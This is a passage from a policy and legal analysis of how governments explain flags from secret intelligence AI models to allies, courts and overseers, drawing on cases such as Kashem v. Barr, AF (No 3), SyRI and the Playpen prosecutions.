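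Their solution is an international body that receives the details in confidence, has its own experts check them, and publishes only its conclusions. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked partly this way. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serb forces returned to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. The tribunal developed procedures to protect confidential intelligence, and the United States then supplied material that helped it indict Slobodan Milošević.

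The IAEA began accepting intelligence from its members about one another in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that as the agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The finding supports the paper's theory, but the agency's inspection powers also grew in those years, and nobody can count facilities that remain hidden.

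This arrangement gives power to whoever supplies the intelligence. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in Ethics & International Affairs, reports that the United States shares the most intelligence with the IAEA, and that this has led the agency to scrutinise Iran more and US allies such as Pakistan less. The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts fewer inspections. Confidential channels also don't stop governments from going to the press. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) discusses a document on Iran's nuclear work that officials from a country critical of the programme reportedly leaked, and urges the IAEA to handle such allegations carefully.

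A government that cites sources and methods when it refuses to explain a flag may have another reason that it doesn't mention. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken international rules by showing how often states break them.

The United States and its partner could try something similar for the factory. A few experts whom both governments trust would read the emails, run the model with and without them, and report whether the evidence supported the flag. The partner would get an independent check without learning about the emails. But it would still have no reasons to give its own court, and the experts would need consent from any third country before reading its intelligence.

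### Sharing the model instead of its explanations

ICD 403 and its criteria don't mention AI models, but the directive's distinction between disclosure and release is useful here. If the United States keeps the model on its own computers and lets the partner submit sites, the partner never holds a copy. US staff can log the queries, look for signs of copying and end access. One disadvantage for the partner is that its queries reveal which sites interest it.

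If the United States hands over the weights, the partner can test the model in private and look for disguises that would hide its own installations from the model. The United States can't take the copy back. The ban on passing intelligence to others would be hard to enforce, since the partner could train a second model on the first one's outputs and share that. As with the exchanges that NSPM-11 ordered, the copy would include any secrets the model had memorised, so the safest model to share is one trained only on releasable data.

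Private testing is valuable because it doesn't depend on American honesty. Suppose the US reports that the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent sites. If the partner runs the model on 40 fertiliser works it knows are genuine, it should expect about one flag. If the model flags ten, it works badly on plants like the partner's, even if the US figure is accurate for the sites the Americans tested.

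Joint training makes third-party consent more complicated. Suppose five governments each contribute examples of missile-fuel plants. The model is plausibly the product of a "combined effort", and if so, the United States would need the other four to consent before releasing it to a sixth. Sharing the model's flags might require the same consent, and an explanation that cited a similar plant could expose one government's records to another. The five would do better to agree, before training, on which outputs and kinds of explanation each may share, and with whom.

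Allies already share software that displays a model's detections. NATO, for example, bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. The United States shares classified military information under its National Disclosure Policy rather than ICD 403, so that policy probably governs much of what allied users see. Governments rarely publish the detailed arrangements between them, so readers can't tell from the public intelligence rules whether an allied operator can open the image behind a detection or sees only a box and a score.

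That difference matters most when a detection could lead to a strike. The US criteria require special authorisation, including referral to the National Security Council, for intelligence that would support lethal action. Officials could hardly authorise thousands of detections a day one by one, so where those criteria apply, they would probably have to approve a whole feed in advance. The approval could specify what must accompany every detection, such as the type of sensor, the age of the image, the model's record on that kind of target and whether a person has checked it. Without at least that information, an allied commander would have to decide whether a strike was lawful from only a box marked on an image.

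## Explaining a flag to a court

A foreign partner that finds an explanation inadequate can refuse to help, but a judge can rule against the government for not explaining. Suppose the factory's owner sues to lift the sanctions, and the government replies that the reason for the flag is secret. Courts have accepted several substitutes for a secret reason, which this table lists from the one that would tell the owner the most to the one that would tell the owner the least.

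| What the court accepts | What the owner would learn | Who could test the secret part |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The emails, radar images and shipping records, and how the model scored them | The owner's lawyers and experts |
| A summary or an admission | Selected facts, for example that an order for mixers raised the score | The judge, who compares the summary with the secret |
| A gist, with a security-cleared advocate | The main allegation | The judge and the advocate, who can't discuss the secret with the owner |
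| Inspection by the judge alone | That secret evidence exists | The judge |
| Removing the evidence or dropping the case | Nothing more | Nobody |

The main rulings on secret intelligence concern human judgments, and the main rulings on automated scores come from policing, welfare and consumer credit. Applying any of them to the factory model means arguing by analogy.

### What full disclosure of a model would mean

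Disclosure is the default in US law. *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), a federal appeals ruling on the No Fly List, repeated a 1959 principle that when the government seriously injures someone based on disputed facts, that person must see the evidence and have a chance to show that it is untrue. Secrecy can justify withholding the classified evidence, but generally not the unclassified evidence that accompanies it. The factory's owner could therefore expect to see the shipping records. If the vendor had confused two ports, the owner could prove it, which would invalidate the flag.

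Disclosing the model itself might explain very little. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might instead give a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

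The credit company argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The case is only an analogy for intelligence work, because it rests on a data protection law that does not cover national security. The Court also suggested a counterfactual explanation, which is among the riskiest kinds for an intelligence service because it shows the owner what to hide. But the ruling separates disclosing a model from explaining its output, which lawyers can easily confuse. The owner could receive every weight in the factory model and still have no explanation until an expert ran the model and described what it did.

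### How a summary replaces a secret in a criminal trial

If US prosecutors charged an American broker with breaking export controls by arranging the mixer sale, the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) would govern the secret evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) describes the 1980 Act as a uniform procedure for deciding whether classified information is admissible in federal criminal cases and how to handle it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* stresses that the Act is procedural and does not change a defendant's substantive rights.

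The Act lets a judge settle disputes about secrets before the trial, so that prosecutors know what a trial would expose. The procedure that the U.S. Congress laid down has these steps:

1. Either side can ask for a pretrial conference, at which the judge sets a timetable.
2. At the government's request, the judge orders the defence to protect any classified material it receives.
3. Prosecutors can ask the judge, in private, to let them delete classified details from the material they hand over, summarise it, or admit the facts it would tend to prove.
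4. If the defence expects to reveal classified information in court, it must tell prosecutors beforehand what that information is.
5. The judge holds a hearing, closed if the Attorney General asks, and decides which of this information the defence may use.
6. Prosecutors can then offer a summary or an admission in its place. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense", in the words of the Act quoted in *U.S. v. Libby*.
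7. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block the disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the case, unless a smaller penalty serves justice better. The judge can, for example, dismiss some of the charges, decide an issue against the government or exclude a witness's testimony.

A summary works well when the secret is something a person saw. If an informant watched drums of a fuel ingredient arrive at the factory, prosecutors can offer the statement "A person with access to the site saw the drums arrive in March." The jury learns the fact, and the broker can dispute it with delivery records.

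A model's score is harder to summarise, because "A model scored the factory at 0.94" states a fact about the model and none about the factory. A useful substitute has to add facts about how the score came about and how often such scores are right. It might read:

> The government admits that a computer model led it to investigate this factory. An order for industrial mixers raised the model's score, and without that order the model would not have flagged the site. Of 80 sites the model flagged in the past, 20 did not make missile fuel.

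Admissions like these would help the broker, who could call the mixer supplier as a witness and remind the jury of the 20 mistakes. Access to the model would help more, because no summary written in advance can answer every question an expert could test, such as whether the score would stay high if the same mixer order came from a company known to make fertiliser.

A judge could let the defence test the flag by submitting a limited list of altered inputs. Government technicians would run them while a neutral expert watched, and the judge would release only "flag" or "no flag" for each. Twenty such answers would reveal little about the model's weights, but each could still reveal something about a source, so the judge would have to check every answer before releasing it.

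Prosecutors will often avoid the problem by leaving the model out of the trial. If invoices and a customs inspection prove the illegal sale, the jury doesn't need to hear about the flag. The broker might still want to know about the flag if it was used to justify the search that found the invoices.

### Partial reasons for the No Fly List

CIPA covers only criminal cases, so the factory's owner could not invoke it in a civil suit over sanctions. *Kashem* is the closest American guide for the owner, because the court took its test from an earlier case about sanctions on an Islamic charity. The test is based on the constitutional right to due process, which a foreign owner without ties to the United States might not be able to claim.

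The plaintiffs were four US citizens whom the government had barred from flying. A centre run by the FBI puts people on the No Fly List on "reasonable suspicion" that they pose a threat of terrorism. Until 2015 anyone who complained received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. A lower court found this inadequate, and the government began to give reasons. Three of the plaintiffs then received fairly detailed letters, two of which alleged, for example, that the men had received weapons training in Somalia. The fourth plaintiff's letter mentioned only "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010. All four disputed the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

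As Fisher explained, the government may withhold a reason only if the reason is classified and truly affects national security, and only if no reasonable measure, such as an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with a clearance, would reduce the unfairness without harming security. A court should make the government say what it has withheld, why, and why a less drastic measure would not work.

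The plaintiffs still lost. After reading the classified filings, the judges accepted that the government could not provide even a summary of the remaining reasons. They added that showing those reasons to a cleared lawyer would not have helped, because the government had generally disclosed its reasons and had not withheld the "sole or predominant" one. Outsiders can't check that finding for the man who went to Yemen, whose letter mentioned a trip but nothing he allegedly did on it.

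The factory's owner would have a better argument on this point, because the intercepted emails account for more than half of the rise in the model's score. A government that withheld them would be withholding the predominant reason for the flag.

*Kashem* also bears on whether a score can justify a listing. An agency that nominates someone must rely on intelligence it can put into words, and a hunch isn't enough. A score from a tested model is better evidence than a hunch, but by itself it doesn't describe what the person did. Still, reasonable suspicion is a low standard. The plaintiffs pointed out that it lets the government list someone it believes is probably not a threat. Flags from a model like the screening model described earlier, which are right about 31 per cent of the time, might therefore meet it.

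The plaintiffs' two expert witnesses said they knew of no method that reliably predicts terrorism. The court upheld the listing procedure without requiring the government to show how often its predictions had been right. That figure may not exist for human judgments, but it should exist for a model, and a court could ask for it without exposing any source.

### Britain's closed hearings and the gist

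British courts allow closed hearings, in which the judge considers secret evidence without the affected person or their lawyers present. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the person's interests. The advocate can talk to the person before seeing the secret material, but afterwards needs the court's permission to communicate with them.

The leading case is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), a House of Lords decision usually called *AF (No 3)*. It concerned three men under control orders, which let a minister severely restrict the movements of people suspected of involvement in terrorism. In an earlier round, Lord Hoffmann had argued that special advocates were enough to make such hearings fair. If they were not, he said, the government would have to choose between exposing secrets and giving up an order it thought necessary to protect the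 public. Baroness Hale was less worried about that choice, remarking that authorities under pressure often discover they can disclose more than they first thought.

In February 2009 the European Court of Human Rights largely settled the question in *A v United Kingdom*. It held that an advocate can't do the job usefully unless the affected person knows enough about the allegations to give instructions. The court gave the example of someone accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, who could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported them. General assertions would not be enough if the decision rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material.

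Four months later, nine Law Lords applied this ruling to the control orders and unanimously allowed the men's appeals. According to Macdonald's summary in *New Judgment* (2009), they held that an order violates the right to a fair hearing if it depends decisively on material withheld even in summary form. The required summary of the allegations is called a gist. One of the special advocates told Parliament that the government had since abandoned two of the three orders (evidence reproduced in Worthington, *Control Orders*, 2010). Nobody outside government knows whether it did so to protect sources or because the cases were weak.

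Even strong secret evidence does not excuse the lack of a gist. In one of the cases behind the European ruling, a British tribunal relied on closed material that it thought could have no innocent explanation, and the European judges still found the hearing unfair. This is the sharpest difference from *Kashem*, where the American judges asked whether further disclosure would have changed the result.

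British courts do not always require a gist. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court let the government withhold one from an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and sued for discrimination. But in 2015 the Court of Appeal required the Treasury to give one to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it had cut off from Britain's financial system. The factory's owner would therefore probably be entitled to a gist in a British court.

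"In March you bought industrial mixers to make missile fuel" would be specific enough for the factory's owner to answer, by producing the mixers or showing that a government subsidy had paid for them. "A model found that your site resembles missile-fuel plants" would give the owner no specific claim to rebut. The right to a gist therefore favours explanations that name an event over those that report a score, although naming the event makes it easier for the owner to identify the source.

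A gist about a model must also pass the faithfulness tests described earlier. If the service offers the mixer order as the gist but the model relied mainly on the layout of the yard, the owner could completely refute the allegation without changing the score.

The phrase "to a decisive degree" also becomes hard to apply. Measured by contribution, the emails account for 0.44 of the 0.84 rise in the factory's score, far more than any other input. But removing any one of the three inputs brings the score below the threshold of 0.80, to 0.34 without the emails, 0.51 without the radar images and 0.75 without the shipping records. By that measure all three are decisive, and a government that disclosed only the emails would still have withheld decisive evidence. Courts have not had to choose between these measures, because human decision-makers don't produce such figures.

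The special advocates in *AF* adopted a judge's view that they can usually test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, and suggest innocent interpretations, but can't supply the facts that only the affected person knows. A model would limit them further, because an advocate can find a contradiction between two intercepted emails by reading them but can't find one by reading a table of weights. In 2011 a group of special advocates told the government that they had no practical ability to call evidence of their own. An advocate facing the factory model would need a cleared expert and the right to have the model run.

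### When only the judge sees the evidence

American sanctions law lets the government show classified evidence to a court in private. The owner's lawyers would then argue against evidence they had not seen, and the judge would be the only person outside the government to examine it.

Judges are used to assessing documents and witnesses, not models. Fisher wrote that the government should describe what it withholds through a competent witness with personal knowledge. For an informant's report, that witness could be the officer who handled the informant. But nobody has personal knowledge of why a model's weights produced a score of 0.94. The best available witness is an analyst who has removed inputs, compared the results and checked the model's record. A judge should ask the analyst which tests they ran and which ones failed.

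An expert who inspects a model privately also can't tell just by reading it whether it relied on something the law forbids. US policy bars No Fly nominations based solely on race, religion or national origin. An official can write down the grounds for a nomination, but a learned model contains no such statement. The expert could test for reliance on these traits by changing the names and nationalities in the factory's emails and leaving the purchases as they were. If the score dropped from 0.94 to 0.60, the model was reacting partly to who the people were. The expert would have to choose the changes, because a government that chose them could avoid any that might embarrass it. The expert would also need some assurance that the model tested was the version that raised the flag, which cryptographic proofs may be able to provide.

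In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system, violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from many public bodies to pick out people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The state withheld the risk model and its indicators, even from the court, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It also disputed the claimants' description of SyRI as a self-learning system, and the court said it could not determine who was right because it had not seen the model.

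SyRI is an analogy, since it concerned welfare fraud and the state had no intelligence sources to protect. But the state's argument about evasion was much the same as an intelligence service's. The judges found that the law lacked safeguards to make up for the secrecy, though they did not reject the state's argument outright.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case closer to security work in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, C-817/19). EU countries check airline passengers' data against preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court held that, because the criteria must be set in advance, countries cannot use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, an analysis of the judgment, reports that the Court also warned that AI may be too opaque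 for anyone to work out why a program matched a particular passenger, which would leave the passenger unable to challenge the match effectively.

The ban may be narrower than it appears. Developers could train a model, have officials review it, and then fix its weights so that nothing changed without human review. The factory model works this way. The warning about opacity is harder to address, because fixed weights can be as difficult to understand as changing ones.

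The Court of Justice also said that in a lawsuit, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them. The passenger must be able to do so as well, except where state security is at risk. That exception lets the judge alone inspect the material, but this doesn't help if no one can explain the program. A court that took the warning seriously would have to reject an unexplainable match even after seeing all the secret material behind it.

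### When the secret drops out of the case

A government can also keep its secret by having the evidence removed from the case. The US government does this in civil suits through the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash had asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

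The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the state secrets privilege. If the judge finds a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, neither side can use the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2011) reports that courts have varied greatly in what they do next. Some let the case continue without the evidence, while others dismiss the case. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), an appeals court dismissed a suit against a company accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to secret detention, because it saw no feasible way to hear the case without revealing secrets.

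The privilege would not suit a government defending sanctions on the factory, because the government couldn't use the emails either. It would be more useful to the government if the owner sued the company that built the model. The government could then intervene and claim that any trial would reveal how the model worked, and the owner might lose without learning anything.

In a criminal case, the government bears the consequences of secrecy. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a child pornography website with more than 150,000 members, and ran it for two weeks. Visitors used software that hid their locations, so the FBI used a hacking tool that made their computers reveal identifying details. Lawyers for Jay Michaud, one of those charged, asked for the tool's full code so that an expert could check what it had done to his computer. The FBI had offered part of the code and a record of the data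 the tool had sent, according to the Associated Press' *Child porn case dropped as US refuses to show software code*.

Judge Robert Bryan at first ordered full disclosure under a protective order. He admitted many of the technical details were "lost on me", but thought the basic question was simple: if the government says it caught someone by hacking, it should say how. Prosecutors then showed him classified material in private, and he changed his mind about disclosure, though he still thought the code was important. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Procedural History and Case Status* (2016) recognised both Michaud's right to review the code and the government's right to withhold it. The defence did not have to accept the government's word that the code contained nothing helpful.

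A week later Bryan excluded the evidence the tool had produced, as Threatpost's *Judge Tosses Evidence Gathered by FBI’s Tor Exploit* reported. In March 2017 prosecutors asked to drop the charges. They told the court they had to choose between disclosure and dismissal, and that disclosure was "not currently an option", according to TechCentral.ie's *US DoJ drops child porn case to avoid disclosing Tor exploit* (2017).

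This outcome was unusual, since most Playpen defendants were convicted (Owsley, 2017, *Network investigative source code and due process*). The code was classified, but the crime had nothing to do with intelligence, so the case is only partly about national security. It is still a close parallel for a model, because the FBI was willing to show what the tool had produced but not how it worked, much as an intelligence service might disclose a score and its inputs but withhold the weights.

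A second Playpen case before the same judge shows how unreliable a private inspection can be. David Tippens argued that the tool might have left his computer open to someone else, who could have planted the images. In November 2016, after a closed hearing under CIPA, Bryan ruled that the code was material but not "relevant and helpful" to the defence, so prosecutors could withhold it. He relied partly on the government's assurance that the portions already disclosed were enough to test the theory. The two sides later agreed on a written statement that it was "possible" for such a tool to change a computer's security settings, but the statement did not address whether this tool had done so. A statement that "models can make mistakes" would be just as uninformative about the factory.

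At trial, Tippens produced documents, apparently from WikiLeaks, that he said described government tools that could hack a computer without leaving a trace. Prosecutors had them excluded as classified, although anyone could read them online. Bryan then dismissed two of the three charges. His *Order on Government's Motion Seeking Clarification* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2017) explained that the assumptions behind his earlier finding had "eroded" and that the government might have misstated what the code could show. He had seen the secret evidence himself but had depended on one side to explain it. A judge who inspects a secret model should be ready to repeat the inspection when new evidence appears, preferably with an expert who works for the court.

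No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decided whether a government may rely on a secret intelligence model's score against someone who can't see the reasons for it. Agencies may be using flags only as leads and proving their cases with other evidence. The people affected may also be unaware that a model was involved. ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients of intelligence that AI helped produce it, but doesn't require them to tell the person the model flagged.

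## Explaining the model to overseers

Someone who never learns that a model flagged them cannot challenge the flag in court. Overseers are best placed to question it, since they hold security clearances and check an agency's work for legislators, judges or the public. In the factory case, the inspector general's staff are allowed to read the intercepted emails, so secrecy should not prevent them from seeing the full explanation. They also have to judge the model across all its flags.

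### Who may look behind the secrecy

| Overseer | What it can demand | Where that falls short for a model |
|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Any intelligence material they ask for, with "due regard" for protecting sources and methods | Members have to know that a model exists before they can ask about it |
| Inspector General of the Intelligence Community | Direct access to records and staff, whatever their classification | The Director of National Intelligence can stop a review to protect vital national security interests, but must give Congress the reasons |
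| Agency privacy and civil liberties officers | Their own agency's records | They work for the head of the agency they check |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Information it needs to rule on a surveillance request, with outside advisers if it wants them | It sees mainly what the government puts in the request |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agencies' records on counterterrorism, except covert action | It can't work without a quorum |
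| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Documents, help from staff and access to systems | The commissioner depends on a small panel for technical advice |
| Dutch review bodies | One approves intrusive powers in advance, and another has direct access to the services' data afterwards | The first rules before the model has produced any results |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Any information except cabinet secrets, including explanations from staff | Its recommendations don't bind the agencies |

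None of these bodies has a clear legal right to run a model on inputs it chooses, although British access to systems and the Canadian right to explanations come close.

Much depends on what an overseer thinks to ask for, as the surveillance court shows. The law professor Ashley Deeks expects the court to require information about a model's training data and error rates when the government wants to watch a particular person. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts that the court would do so unprompted and suggests that Congress make it compulsory. Under Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, the court periodically reviews the programme's rules but issues no individual orders. The programme targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024. Patel proposes that the court use its periodic reviews to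 examine any AI involved.

Outsiders would then have to wait to learn what the court had decided. In *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, Rijo (2026) reported on 28 November that the ruling on the programme's renewal in March was still secret while Congress was considering whether to renew the law itself.

### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be well suited to review an intelligence model independently. Its members may read classified records, and it has already reported on facial recognition at US airports. But it needs at least three of its five seats filled to conduct oversight, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), and in early 2025 it had only one member.

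President Trump had removed its Democratic members that January, and the chair was already due to leave. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The Record explained that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that decision in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026, and Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarised the ruling as holding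 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies.

The board's own case was still open in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members. Days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel was considering removals from two obscure boards, probably including this one.

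The Supreme Court's decision makes it hard for LeBlanc and Felten to win. The board still can't open a review of any intelligence model unless the president and the Senate have since filled enough seats. Even a full board would be weaker than before if the president could dismiss members over a critical report.

### The double black box

In a 2025 book, which she summarised in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that the condition of these bodies matters more once agencies use AI. Her argument starts with classification, which keeps journalists, academics and most litigants from seeing national security decisions. The public therefore relies on a few insiders to stand in for it, including members of Congress, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers.

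Opaque models make oversight harder. The Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values* describes a government lawyer who can ask a human official which facts mattered but may be unable to find out which facts affected an algorithm's output. The lawyer may also be unable to trace a contractor's training data, and so can't tell whether any of it was collected without a required warrant. Engineers end up making choices that amount to policy, such as which outcomes a model should favour. Legislators may not know that an agency used AI to produce an important report, which makes it hard to decide what to investigate.

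Secrecy and opacity then make each other worse. Secrecy limits how many people can look for a model's mistakes, and only some of them understand the technology, so a small group can agree on a wrong view without anyone challenging it. Opacity gives the agency another way to avoid justifying itself, because officials who can't explain a flag may say that the explanation is classified, and few people can check. If the flag proves wrong, secrecy can hide which agency acted on it, and the long chain of developers, contractors and users makes it hard to tell who made the error. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

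Much of the argument is prediction, and one of its best examples doesn't involve AI. ODNI misunderstood how some of the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the surveillance court about them. Officials who made this mistake with ordinary software could certainly make it with a neural network.

The comparison with human officials is less convincing, because a model is easier to examine than a person in one respect. An inspector who can run the model can remove the intercepted emails from its input and see the score fall to 0.34, but can't make an analyst forget the emails and judge the factory again.

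### Deeks's remedies and their critics

In a March lecture reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), Deeks called for Congress to pass a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law on covert action. The president would have to approve high-risk uses. Congress would also receive regular reports, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and set up a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Within the executive branch, several agencies would review each high-risk tool together, with their lawyers involved from the start. Deeks also proposed an expert board similar to the privacy board.

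Some of the checks Deeks suggests lie outside these institutions. An ally that the United States needs for an operation may learn which tools the Americans use and can object to them. Technology companies and state governments sometimes have similar leverage. Deeks admits that none of these checks is complete, and she doubts that international agreements would help much because countries could hardly enforce them.

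Patel agrees about the problem but questions whether the remedies would work. Notices about covert action and military force each concern an identifiable event, whereas a model may run continuously and produce thousands of results. Legislators would have to decide which results warrant a notice, and may lack the expertise to understand what they received. Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the agencies, since the companies are pressing the agencies to adopt AI.

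A statute could meet the first objection by requiring notice when the model changes instead of when it flags something. The service would notify Congress when it gave the factory model a new purpose, added a new kind of data or began applying it to people as well as sites. That might produce a few notices a year.

Patel proposes adding more detailed public disclosure. Congress already requires officials to review important surveillance court opinions for release, and the published versions have shown outsiders how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. Agencies can evidently reveal more than they usually say they can. Patel also hoped to build on NSM-25, which required yearly inventories of high-impact AI systems and reports from the staff who oversaw them, with public versions of the reports where practicable. NSPM-11 later replaced that memorandum.

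### Why access is not yet an explanation

The agencies can answer Deeks that cleared overseers can see everything, and the law largely supports them. The service may keep secrets from the factory's owner, but it isn't entitled to refuse an inspector general merely because a record is highly classified.

Full access, however, does not by itself give overseers an explanation. The inspector general's office would learn no more from the model's weights alone than the factory's owner would in court. The office also needs staff who can design tests, computers that can run the model, and permission to choose the inputs.

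The computing alone can be a serious obstacle. To check the three SHAP contributions for each of 10,000 sites, the office must run the model on all eight combinations of the inputs for each site, or at least 80,000 runs in total. At two seconds a run, one suitable machine would take about 44 hours. An office without such a machine on a Top Secret network would have to ask the service to do the runs, and would then rely on the organisation it was supposed to check.

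The best publicly documented example of an overseer with technical help is Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who supervises the surveillance powers of the intelligence agencies and the police and can consult a Technical Advisory Panel. The panel has six members, each contracted for 20 days a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. That makes 120 contracted days a year for all of the commissioner's work, which covers three intelligence agencies, with a combined budget of £4.5 billion, and about 600 other bodies. The panel's chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, says she works more than her allotted days.

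The members join inspections and help inspectors phrase technical questions and understand the answers. They have attended AI workshops at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and trained judges and inspectors in the subject. In April 2025 they published a guide to judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. By law they can demand documents and information, but they have never used this power, because Calder prefers to build trust with the agencies.

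Overseers' trust in MI5, the domestic security service, has proved misplaced at least twice. MI5 knew by 2016 that it was mishandling some of the data it had collected, but did not tell the commissioner's office. After the problems emerged, inspectors spent 48 days on four inspections in 2019, with the panel's help. A tribunal found in 2023 that MI5 had unlawfully kept millions of people's data. In 2025 the BBC revealed that MI5 had also given the office false information about a violent agent, and that the office had softened a critical report as a result.

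The overseers in both cases had the right to look, but they did not know where the problem was, or they accepted an assurance without testing it. An inspector who accepts that a model is "90 per cent accurate" without asking what the figure measures would repeat the second mistake.

The panel's experts can probably spot this kind of error, but only if someone consults them. Computer Weekly understands that the commissioner did not consult them before approving a secret order against Apple in January 2025. Critics also consider the panel too close to the agencies because half of its members come from the defence industry or the intelligence services. That background can help experts find hidden weaknesses but can also make them slow to suspect any.

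### What outsiders found in Britain

Privacy International, a campaign group that helped to bring the case against MI5, tried to find out from the outside how intelligence agencies use AI. On 3 November 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which focuses on Britain. It found that agencies appear to use AI to gather and process huge quantities of public and private data. The systems can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets.

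The group concluded that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules, and that they therefore use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". It also noted that in July 2025 the government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI.

The findings on what the agencies do can only be tentative because Privacy International relied on leaked documents, vague procurement notices and officials' public remarks. It hedges these findings with "appear" and "likely". The findings on legal exemptions are firmer because anyone can check a statute. The conclusion about consequences goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the commissioner's inspectors and the technology panel do examine the agencies' work, and outsiders can't tell how strict they are about AI.

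That uncertainty is a drawback of the arrangement. The panel's full reports are classified, and when asked how the agencies use AI, Calder referred the question back to them. The public therefore has to trust both the agencies and the people who check them. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, suggests that panel members could also give evidence to Parliament's intelligence committee, in private where necessary. Calder fears that more formal procedures would add bureaucracy without improving the advice.

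### A file an overseer could use

An overseer with limited time needs the service to prepare a file on each important model in advance. The audits and model registry that ICD 505 requires could supply part of this file. For the factory model, the file might contain the following.

| Entry | What the service records | What the overseer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model finds missile-fuel plants and may not be used to track individuals | Whether staff have stretched its use |
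| Data sources | Every dataset, how the service or its contractor got it, and under what legal authority | Whether any of the collection was unlawful |
| Error rates by group | Wrong flags and missed plants for each country and type of owner | Whether mistakes fall mainly on some people |
| Samples of wrong flags | The inputs, explanation and consequences of cases the overseer picked at random | Why the model errs and whether anyone put the harm right |
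| Changes over time | Each new version or threshold, with test results | Whether the tested model is the one in use |
| Refusals to explain | Who asked, what the service withheld, and whether a fuller explanation exists | Whether secrecy was the real reason |

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. The simpler screening model described earlier wrongly flags 198 of 9,900 innocent sites, or 2 per cent. Suppose that immigrants from one country own 1,500 of those sites, and that the model wrongly flags 120 of them, or 8 per cent. It then wrongly flags 78 of the other 8,400, or 0.9 per cent. The service could truthfully report a 2 per cent error rate while innocent owners from that country were almost nine times as likely as other innocent owners to face an investigation.

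Missed plants are harder to count. The screening model misses 10 plants among the 9,712 sites it doesn't flag, so an overseer who investigated 100 of those sites at random would probably find none. A better test uses plants the service identified without the model. If the service learned of 30 plants from informants, the overseer can check how many of them the model would have flagged. This gives only a rough estimate of the share of plants the model detects, because the informants may have found unusually visible ones.

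The overseer should choose the samples, because a service that picks its own examples will tend to offer mistakes it has already corrected. For each wrong flag, the overseer can ask whether the service sent a correction to everyone who received the original explanation.

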